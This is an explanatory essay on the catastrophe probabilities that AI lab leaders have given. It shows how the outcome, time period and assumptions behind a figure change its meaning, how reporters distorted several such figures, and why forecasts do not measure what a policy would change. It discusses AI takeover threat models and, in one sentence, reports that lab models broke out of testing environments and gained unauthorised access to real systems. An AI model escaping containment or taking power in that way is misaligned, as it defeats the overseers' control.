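# What AI lab leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe do and do not justify

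## The figures lab leaders have given, and in what words

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Since 2023, interviewers have asked for the P(doom) of the founders and chief executives of the companies building the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of these leaders have given a number, most often between 10% and 25%, while continuing to develop AI.

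Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to such a catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to create a biological agent, or they could lose control of it. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Researchers think it could arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend.

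### The term, and the kind of number it stands for

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was asking why people had for so long overestimated the probability of the world ending from any cause, not just AI. One suggested explanation was that frightening people is good marketing. The term remained shorthand among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public.

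Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, dislikes the term "p(doom)", though some people assume it comes from him. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses at parties about when advanced AI would arrive, and that they then traded p(doom) guesses instead.

The number is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Suppose a traveller has forty minutes to change planes and puts the chance of making the connection at 80%. The 80% expresses how strongly the traveller expects to make it, given what they know about the airport and the airline, and it helps them decide whether to look up the next flight. It isn't a count of successes from a hundred attempts at the same connection. A gate agent who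 knows that the incoming plane is late may say 30%. The two figures differ because the traveller and the agent have different information, not because either has miscounted.

*What is "p(doom)"?*, an introductory explanation, applies the same reading to AI. A p(doom) of 20% is the probability a person assigns to catastrophe, not the share of similar past cases that ended in doom. The word "doom" does not imply that the catastrophe is inevitable.

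### What the leaders said

In order of date, founders and chief executives have answered as follows.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Question or topic | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011, written reply to emailed questions | Chance of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate" |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023, podcast interview | Probability of an AI catastrophe | 10% to 25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
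| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | February 2024, podcast interview | Size of the risk | No number: "Worth researching really carefully" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | March 2024, debate at the Abundance Summit | Risk that AI ends humanity | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" |
| Musk | October 2024, investment conference in Riyadh | Prospects for AI | "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" |
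| Musk | 2025, interview with Senator Ted Cruz | How likely the annihilation of humanity is | "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent… in five to ten years" |
| Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025, podcast interview | Chance of a catastrophic outcome | 0% to 10% |
| Amodei | 17 September 2025, conference in Washington | "p(doom) number" | "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" |
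| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025, video interview | Size of the risk | No number: "Big enough to take seriously" |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | 20 May 2026, lecture at Oxford | None; Clark raised it | No number: "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" |

Amodei's two answers, given in quite different settings, are probably the most quoted. He gave the range of 10% to 25% in a conversation of nearly two hours with the investor Logan Bartlett. The episode listing for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) has a segment near the end titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe", and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted the wording eleven days later. He gave the single figure of 25% on stage when, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, the outlet's chief executive, Jim VandeHei,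 asked for his p(doom) number. Amodei answered "I really hate that term", then gave the 25% and put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%.

Reporters made that reply more definite than it was. Amodei did not mention extinction. Axios told readers the question was about AI destroying humanity, although in its own post on X, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025), VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". The TechRadar article described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, interpreted the future that might go badly as "our existence".

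Musk has kept to nearly the same range, in looser words. His answer at the Abundance Summit ended with "or something like that", according to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, which took it from a *Business Insider* report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that Musk, who was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, introduced the figure he gave in Riyadh by saying that AI was "most likely going to be great". Reilly, writing in *The Spectator*, prints the Riyadh sentence in slightly different words. Reilly is also the source for the exchange with Cruz, the only one of the three in which Musk gave a time period. In July 2025, after xAI released its model Grok 4, Musk said that even if the outcome was not going to be good, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", a remark that Axios set beside Amodei's.

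Legg's answer is the oldest and the one that lists most often misdate. He gave it in 2011, when his company was about a year old, in reply to a standard set of questions that a LessWrong member was emailing to AI researchers. He wrote that much depended on definitions, since extinction within a year of something like human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. His answer for the shorter period was "I don't know", immediately followed by "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the correct year. At least one widely consulted list instead gives May 2025, when an editor looked up the old page, so an admission of ignorance from 2011 now appears there as a current estimate of "5–50%" by a senior figure at Google.

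List-makers have similarly distorted the views of Altman and Hassabis, entering both as ">0%" although neither gave a figure in the interviews above. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, also declined to give a number when the podcaster Lex Fridman raised the subject in 2025. Axios reported that he told Fridman "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. Clark's "non-zero", which NDTV took from *The Guardian*'s account of the lecture, would be true of a probability of one in a billion or of nine in ten. The context is more informative, because Clark told the students that it was important to state clearly that the risk had not gone away, and that humanity would do better to slow AI down if it could.

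Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that she stopped at "It's not zero" because anything beyond that would be guessing. People who do give numbers sometimes agree with her. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN, as quoted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Declining to give a number is therefore weak evidence that a leader thinks the risk is small. Ibrahim, Altman and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but included no probability.

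The range widens further among founders outside the largest labs. In 2024, Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, put the probability at 50% over what he called an undefined time period. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who founded AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess and calls the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The campaign group PauseAI puts many such answers in one column in its *List of p(doom) values*, between entries for Russian roulette and shark attacks. Above the list, it warns that the people included do not share a definition and that many name no time horizon.

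### The exchange of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, these figures circulated mainly among people who already followed AI. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years doing this work at OpenAI and, according to TechSpot (2026), had moved to Anthropic only that July.

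In the posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they must therefore reach superintelligence first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake. Coxon objected that the work could not match the pressure on it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

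The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Within hours he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He judged the risk from current models to be low and worried about what might follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves. GDN Online noted that he did not say how humanity would then die. His colleague Samuel Marks added that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios printed all three posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

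Hubinger is senior staff at Anthropic, but he did not found the company and does not run it, and the word "personally" marks the figure as his own. Press accounts blurred this a little when Stanciuc called him "a serving executive" and Fortune (2026) called him the company's head of alignment. Nothing in the exchange makes "more than 10%" an official Anthropic estimate or a revision of Amodei's 25%, which he gave in answer to a differently worded question.

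The posts reached far more people than any earlier statement of this kind. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon's had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by 10 September Fortune put the count at over 150 million views. Amodei had publicly given a higher figure a year before, but that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that another safety resignation would normally have looked fairly innocuous, but that this one spread because the public was already primed for it and because fear is the simplest story to tell.

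A difference in how people use such figures also played a part. Inside a lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, people compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Many readers concluded that Hubinger had either made a terrible public relations blunder or was advertising the power of Anthropic's products, some weeks before the company was due to go public.

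### What listeners conclude

People who hear these figures tend to draw one or more of four conclusions. A person can accept some of these and reject others. For example, someone who believes the number can think that one company's withdrawal would achieve nothing, and a person can want a law even if they dismiss the number.

The simplest interpretation of these figures is that the risk is about as high as the speakers say. Axios' editors leaned this way in September, arguing that insiders see models before the public does, so it "seems reckless not to take them seriously". They conceded in the same article that the warnings were impossible to validate. The page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes a weaker position, presenting the numbers as reports of an emergency from across the field without vouching for their accuracy.

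Other listeners decide that the speakers don't mean what they say. Sceptics were saying this about AI companies well before 2026, and Coxon anticipated it by writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". SiliconANGLE reported that the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar had proposed a test. If Anthropic was honest, the risk should appear in its S-1, the filing that describes an American company's business and risks to investors before it first sells shares to the public.

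A listener who believes the leaders may instead conclude that they should stop. PauseAI uses its list to make this case, telling visitors that however high their own p(doom), they probably agree that companies should not gamble with everyone's future. Coxon resigned for a similar reason, while Hubinger, who believes the danger is real, stayed.

The remaining conclusion is for governments. On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, and he announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

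## Which outcome, by when, and assuming what

Before drawing any of these conclusions from a percentage, a listener needs to know which outcome the speaker has in mind, the period in which it might happen, and what the speaker assumes about the world in the meantime. Amodei's 25% came with a vague outcome ("really, really badly"), no period and no stated assumptions. Hubinger gave an outcome and a period. Changing the outcome, period or assumptions can change the number several-fold, even when the speaker's beliefs stay the same.

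### The outcome

Extinction, the narrowest outcome that people call doom, means that no human is left alive. Loss of control, or AI takeover, means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, defined loss of control in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described AI systems that even a president would be as powerless to stop as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

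Permanent disempowerment is a broader outcome in which people survive but never regain control over their future, whether they lost it in a sudden takeover, gave it up gradually, or lost it to a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. Mass-casualty misuse can be catastrophic without being existential. For example, a group that used AI to design a virus might kill hundreds of millions of people but leave the survivors able to rebuild. "Really badly" could cover all of these outcomes and perhaps a major war.

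An outcome is at least as probable as any narrower outcome it includes. Anyone who puts extinction at 10% must put "things go really, really badly" at 10% or more, but someone who puts "really, really badly" at 25% could put extinction at almost any lower number. Amodei and Hubinger could therefore hold the same opinion.

In April 2023, Christiano published a list of his probabilities after people misread some figures he had given on a podcast. The list shows how far apart the answers can be. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

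| Outcome | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| AI takeover, including by later systems that AI itself builds | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so adding the rows would count some outcomes more than once. The 20% combines the 11% for deaths in a takeover with 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war, during the rapid change that powerful AI would bring. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, the same 9%, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. By Christiano's estimates, most people would survive in about half of takeovers.

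Christiano could truthfully have answered 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% if someone had asked for his p(doom) that day. One widely consulted list gives his answer as 50%. He also warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. The gap between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless, but 46% is higher than 20% mostly because it refers to a different outcome.

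People also differ in how much of their probability of doom comes from mass death. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three-quarters of his estimate, while the death of most humans makes up less than half of Christiano's. Their overall estimates differ almost fourfold, but their estimates for mass death differ only about twofold.

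In a comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a reader imagines a conversation in which such a difference goes unnoticed. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob also thinks disempowerment is very likely, but he takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he answers 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely. They agree that it is very likely but never discuss their actual disagreement, which is whether AI is worth building despite it.

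Journalists have made the same mistake with real people. In September 2026, Semafor reported remarks by Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano together under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", but Christiano had written about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Semafor also quoted Christiano's words "most people could die" without their conditions. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), those words describe what could follow if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment and then permanently lose control of it.

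### The period

The probability of a catastrophe within a given period can only grow as the period gets longer. To convert a figure from one period to another, a listener needs the hazard, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

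If Hubinger's figure is taken as exactly 10% in ten years, it implies a constant annual risk of about 1.05%. If that risk continued for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 54%. Under this assumption, "1% a year", "10% in a decade" and "54% by the end of the century" all express the same view, though a listener could attribute them to an optimist, a worrier and a pessimist.

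Even if Amodei and Hubinger mean the same outcome, nobody can rank them by their numbers, because Amodei did not name a period. If his 25% covers the rest of the century, the same formula converts it to less than 4% per decade at a constant hazard, well below the minimum Hubinger gave. If it covers ten years, it is much higher than that minimum.

But few people who give such figures would accept a constant hazard, which suits dangers that stay much the same from year to year, such as a large asteroid impact. Hubinger's worry is about self-improving systems rather than current models, so for him the hazard must be small now and larger later. It might then fall again, because if people build superintelligence and it turns out to be safe, most of the danger may be over. Someone who thinks this might give 10% for the next decade and only 12% for the century. Someone who expects today's methods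 to stall, but thinks any later, more capable AI will be hard to align, might give 1% for the decade and 40% for the century.

Christiano's published figures imply that the annual risk of irreversible loss of control rises after the first year. In a footnote to his September 2026 statement, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so the annual risk has to average almost 6% in the second and third years to reach 15%. He also said in his Toronto lecture that "much of the risk is further out", though he saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

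These calculations treat the figures as more exact than Christiano does. He says they communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is and don't come from a model. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin's Next Web article, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), is firmer than that. Someone choosing between 1% and 10% might choose 10% even if their estimate were still 4% or 5%, so his answer doesn't show whether his estimate had more than doubled since September.

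Some periods start when advanced AI arrives rather than on a calendar date. Christiano's 2023 figures for mass death and a spoiled future cover the ten years after people build powerful AI. Legg's distinction between a year and a million years also counted from the arrival of something like human-level AI. To turn such a figure into a probability by 2040, a listener also needs to know when the speaker expects the AI to arrive. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no time limit and uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

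### The assumptions

An unconditional estimate is a probability that catastrophe happens, averaged over everything the speaker thinks people might do, including taking precautions. A conditional estimate is a probability given some assumption. If D is the catastrophe and S is the creation of superintelligence within the period, the unconditional estimate is P(D), and P(D | S) is the probability of D given S. They are related as follows:

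P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S)

The last term covers catastrophes that don't need superintelligence, such as some kinds of misuse. For someone who thinks these are negligible, P(D) is the chance of superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave a p(doom) of 50% if superintelligence is created. That figure is much higher than Musk's 10% to 20%, but a person who agreed with Irving and thought superintelligence 40% likely in the period under discussion would have an unconditional estimate of 20%. Someone else could reach 20% by thinking superintelligence 80% likely and catastrophe 25% likely if superintelligence is created. These two people would report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how fast AI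 will advance and how hard it is to align. King makes this point about arguments over p(doom), where one person may be disputing whether language models can ever match human abilities and the other whether superintelligence would be hard to control.

Yoshua Bengio gave some of the inputs to his estimate, which few others have done. He told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities within ten years, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If the second figure assumes the first, multiplying them gives more than 25%, which is higher than the roughly 20% he stated.

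This need not be a mistake, because Bengio used other inputs too, and an attempt to turn AI against humanity might fail. If at most four in five such attempts ended in catastrophe, the product could come down to 20%. That calculation leaves out the 50% chance that human-level AI arrives after the decade ends. If Bengio's 20% has no deadline, and he expects human-level AI to arrive eventually and to be just as dangerous when it does, then at most two in five attempts can end in catastrophe. The published inputs don't show which he believed, so his 20% is compatible with quite different views about how well humanity would defend itself.

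Christiano's figures from late 2026 are more consistent with each other. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In September he had written that, without more robust alignment, he expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence, which implies a probability above one half. Multiplying the two gives at least 17%. This roughly agrees with what he told Patel about the one-year risk if developers go at full speed, which he put at "significantly more than" 10%. The comparison is inexact because people might lose control after the year ended.

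Lists of p(doom) values often include "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He meant the range as a limit on how confident a reasonable person could be, not as his own estimate. In August 2022, he considered what would happen if developers built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, very soon and in a world much like the present one. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. The range was for takeover, not extinction. A person could accept it and still have an unconditional estimate of 3% if they thought such AI unlikely in the period they had in mind.

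### What happened to Hubinger's sentence

Hubinger's post in September 2026 was more complete than most such statements. He put the probability that AI kills all humans "within the next decade", or by September 2036, at "more than 10%". He stated no assumptions, so the natural reading is that this estimate is unconditional and already allows for whatever precautions people will take. Within two days, reporters had changed the period in one version and the assumptions in another.

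A small news site changed the period in the headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026). Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger had given a probability, but for the next ten years. The headline combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed both to Coxon, although the article quotes Hubinger correctly. "The next decade" and "the end of the decade" are easy to confuse, but the difference matters a good deal. At a constant hazard, 10% in ten years is about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and less if the hazard starts low and rises, as Hubinger expects. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would be about 22% in ten years, again at a constant hazard.

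Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), published by the San Francisco news site SFist, adds a condition to Hubinger's estimate. Its opening sentence gives 10% as the chance that AI could kill all humans in the future "without proper safeguards", but the post, which Maxwell prints in full, contains no such condition. The addition makes Hubinger sound less worried than he is. If the risk were 10% without proper safeguards and 2% with them, and both cases were equally likely, the unconditional estimate would be 6%, well below his 10%. The phrase also suggests that proper safeguards are available, which is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no alignment plan for superintelligence.

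Larger outlets were more careful, though not always complete. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept the "more than" that Chen and Maxwell left out of theirs, but omitted the ten-year period. Its wording also changes the outcome slightly. Taken literally, "could" makes this the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a good deal more likely than AI actually doing it. The ambiguity comes partly from Hubinger's post, where he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it" was above 10%.

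The same thing happened to Christiano's Toronto lecture two months later. He had told the audience that if AI development continued as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip", and that he hoped the real risk was lower because governments might intervene. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026) described the coin toss as possibly "the best odds we get" over "the next year or so". This shortened the period from three years to about one and presented his estimate for the most dangerous course as possibly the best case, though Wilkins quotes the condition about rapid development further down.

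Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, avoided the problem by reporting the three-year period without a percentage. Everything can also fit in a headline. The headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) names the outcome and the period, then adds the condition "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps".

### Whether to drop the term

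King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using "p(doom)", first because the term is ambiguous. It can refer to death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, death soon after superintelligence arrives, or about ten other things, so people who don't specify which they mean talk past each other.

King's other reasons concern persuasion. Most people find it odd to put a probability on an event like this, and if the claim itself also seems odd, they tend to reject both the number and the claim. Campaigners convinced the public about climate change and nuclear war while leaving most of the numbers to academics. The term has also become a way for people worried about AI to show they belong to a group, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss them all as "doomers". King advises naming the exact class of events when talking to someone who understands probability,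 and otherwise using plain words such as "it's risky".

King calls the argument about persuasion speculation, based largely on arguing with people on Twitter. The events of September 2026 count somewhat against it, since the public paid attention despite Hubinger's percentage, though people can pay attention to a claim without believing it. One commenter also objected that the belief itself is the badge, and that opponents would mock people who expect AI to kill everyone, whatever term those people used.

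The best argument for keeping the term is that the alternatives can be even less informative. Asked how large the risk is, many researchers will answer "high", which could mean 2% or 80%. Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests for the figure on the interview show *Doom Debates*, says that more than a third either dispute the use of probabilities or give a figure outside 10–90%. He cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who put the figure above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who put it below 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. No plausible difference in definitions would account for a gap that large, so even a badly specified question can identify people who see the world very differently.

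It can't do the same for 10% and 25%, where most of the lab leaders' figures lie. People can hear that a phrase such as "I'm worried about AI" is vague and ask what the speaker means, but a percentage sounds as though somebody has already settled that. The usual reply to King, that such phrases are no clearer, overlooks this difference. Defenders of "p(doom)" also answer that the speaker can define it, for example as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence being built. King recommends nearly the same thing, so the remaining dispute is mainly about whether the term is a useful way to start the conversation. An interviewer who uses it can ask what would happen, by when and on what assumptions, and can print those answers next to the number.

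## Why a forecast does not say what a policy would change

Hubinger's post specified an outcome and a period, and its estimate is most naturally read as unconditional. A reader who fully accepts it still can't infer that Anthropic should stop, or that a law to pause AI development would make anyone safer. Those conclusions depend on comparing the risk if people take that step with the risk if they don't, and an unconditional estimate averages the two.

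### An average over what people might do

The earlier formula split an unconditional estimate by whether people build superintelligence. It can also split the estimate by whether they take an action A, such as signing an international agreement to slow AI development:

P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(not A) × P(D | not A)

Someone who lowers a 20% forecast because they are sure governments will step in may be counting that intervention twice, since the forecast already allows for it.

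Deciding whether to act requires the policy effect, which is the difference in the probability of catastrophe between taking an action and not taking it:

policy effect = P(D if we act) − P(D if we do not)

A negative policy effect means that the action makes catastrophe less likely. An unconditional estimate of 20% can fall by at most 20 percentage points. Making a precaution certain can therefore lower a 0.1% estimate very little, but it might lower a 25% estimate a lot. The policy effect can be larger than the unconditional estimate, because that estimate may already account for a good chance that people will act. None of these estimates shows whether a given policy would remove the whole risk, make no difference or make things worse.

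For an action as large as building advanced AI, D should include catastrophes from every cause. In a 2025 interview with Sundar Pichai, the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose own p(doom) is about 10%, compared p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it, since AI might save civilisation from other threats (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). If AI added a 10% risk but cut the risk from everything else from 5% to 2%, building it would raise the total by about 7 points, not 10.

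### Two forecasters who both say 20%

Maya and Tom both give a p(doom) of 20% for the same outcome and period, and both think there is a 50% chance that governments will slow AI development.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if there is a slowdown | 5% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if there is no slowdown | 35% | 20% |
| Unconditional estimate | 20% | 20% |
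| Policy effect of a slowdown | −30 points | 0 |

Maya's estimate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35%, or 2.5% + 17.5% = 20%. She thinks safety researchers can solve most of the problems if they have time. Tom's estimate is 10% + 10%, which is also 20%. He may think that extra time wouldn't reveal the flaws that matter, or that less careful developers would catch up and cancel out whatever researchers gained.

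Maya should support a slowdown even if it is very expensive. Tom should oppose it, because it would delay the benefits of AI without making anyone safer. A third person could reach 20% by expecting a 30% risk with a slowdown and 10% without, and would oppose the slowdown on safety grounds. All three would give an interviewer the same p(doom) of 20%.

The headline figures can also mislead when they differ. Suppose that Maya and Tom both become 90% confident that a slowdown will happen. Maya's estimate falls to 8% and Tom's stays at 20%. A reporter might well call Tom the more alarmed and expect him to favor a slowdown more strongly. But Maya's view of what a slowdown would achieve has not changed, and her estimate would rise to 35% if the negotiations collapsed.

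Few people can decide by themselves whether the world slows AI development. A campaigner or legislator might raise the chance of a slowdown from 50% to 60%, which by Maya's estimates would lower the total risk from 20% to 17%. To judge whether the campaign is worth the effort, Maya needs to know both how likely it is to succeed and what a slowdown would do.

### Learning that people acted

The "if" in the policy effect refers to taking an action, which is different from learning that someone has taken it. People who go to hospital by ambulance are more likely to die than people who go by taxi, but this is no reason to avoid ambulances, because the ambulance patients were sicker to begin with.

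A slowdown could be bad news in the same way. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, frightening accidents will probably happen, so there is an 80% chance that governments will slow down. If it is easy, the chance is only 20%. A slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30% in the hard case, and from 10% to 4% in the easy one.

On these assumptions, the unconditional estimate is about 21%. Someone who reads that governments have agreed to slow down should raise it to about 25%, because the agreement suggests that alignment is hard. If governments refuse, the same person should lower it to 18%. But a government can't change how hard alignment is by choosing to slow down, so it should compare the average risk with a slowdown (17%) to the average risk without one (30%). Slowing down is therefore a good decision, even though news of the agreement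 should raise people's estimates of the risk.

Estimates of other risks have changed for both kinds of reason. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord explained that the danger from climate change had fallen partly because people had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord called the second change "not causal, but evidential", since the climate had never been as sensitive as people had feared.

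In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over a hundred years. He later thought that competition between companies had increased the risk since he wrote the book and that better governance had reduced it, and he saw no clear direction for the overall risk. Someone who looked only at the total might miss both effects and conclude that nothing people had done in those years mattered.

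### Asking for both halves of the comparison

No interviewer who asked a lab leader for a p(doom) asked for one figure with a particular policy and another without it. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland did ask for both in a large survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025.

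For each risk in their own area, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe, so the results are not comparable with Amodei's 25% or Hubinger's 10%.

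| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The average estimate for misalignment, the risk closest to what lab leaders mean by losing control, fell by about 8 percentage points to 9%. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, though the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for each. The risks overlap and their outcomes are probably correlated, so adding their probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

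If these are policy effects, the experts expected fairly modest measures to remove a little under half of the two largest risks. That would be a strong argument for the measures, but Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have pictured voluntary safety tests while another pictured an international treaty. They didn't ask which measures would work. The largest risks could also fall the most, which could explain some of the pattern. Because participants only had to assume that governments made an effort, some may have taken the effort as a sign of how bad things had become, as in the example of the frightening accidents.

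Journalists tended to omit one half of the comparison or describe it imprecisely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by reporting "a one-in-five chance" of mass harm within five years, without mentioning that this figure assumes no new precautions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column about AI and pathogens, gives 12% with mitigation efforts and more than 20% "without those efforts". This is nearly right, but the higher figure assumes business as usual, which includes the safeguards that companies and governments already have. The gap of about 9 points is therefore an estimate of the effect of further measures, and the effect of all safeguards together could be much larger.

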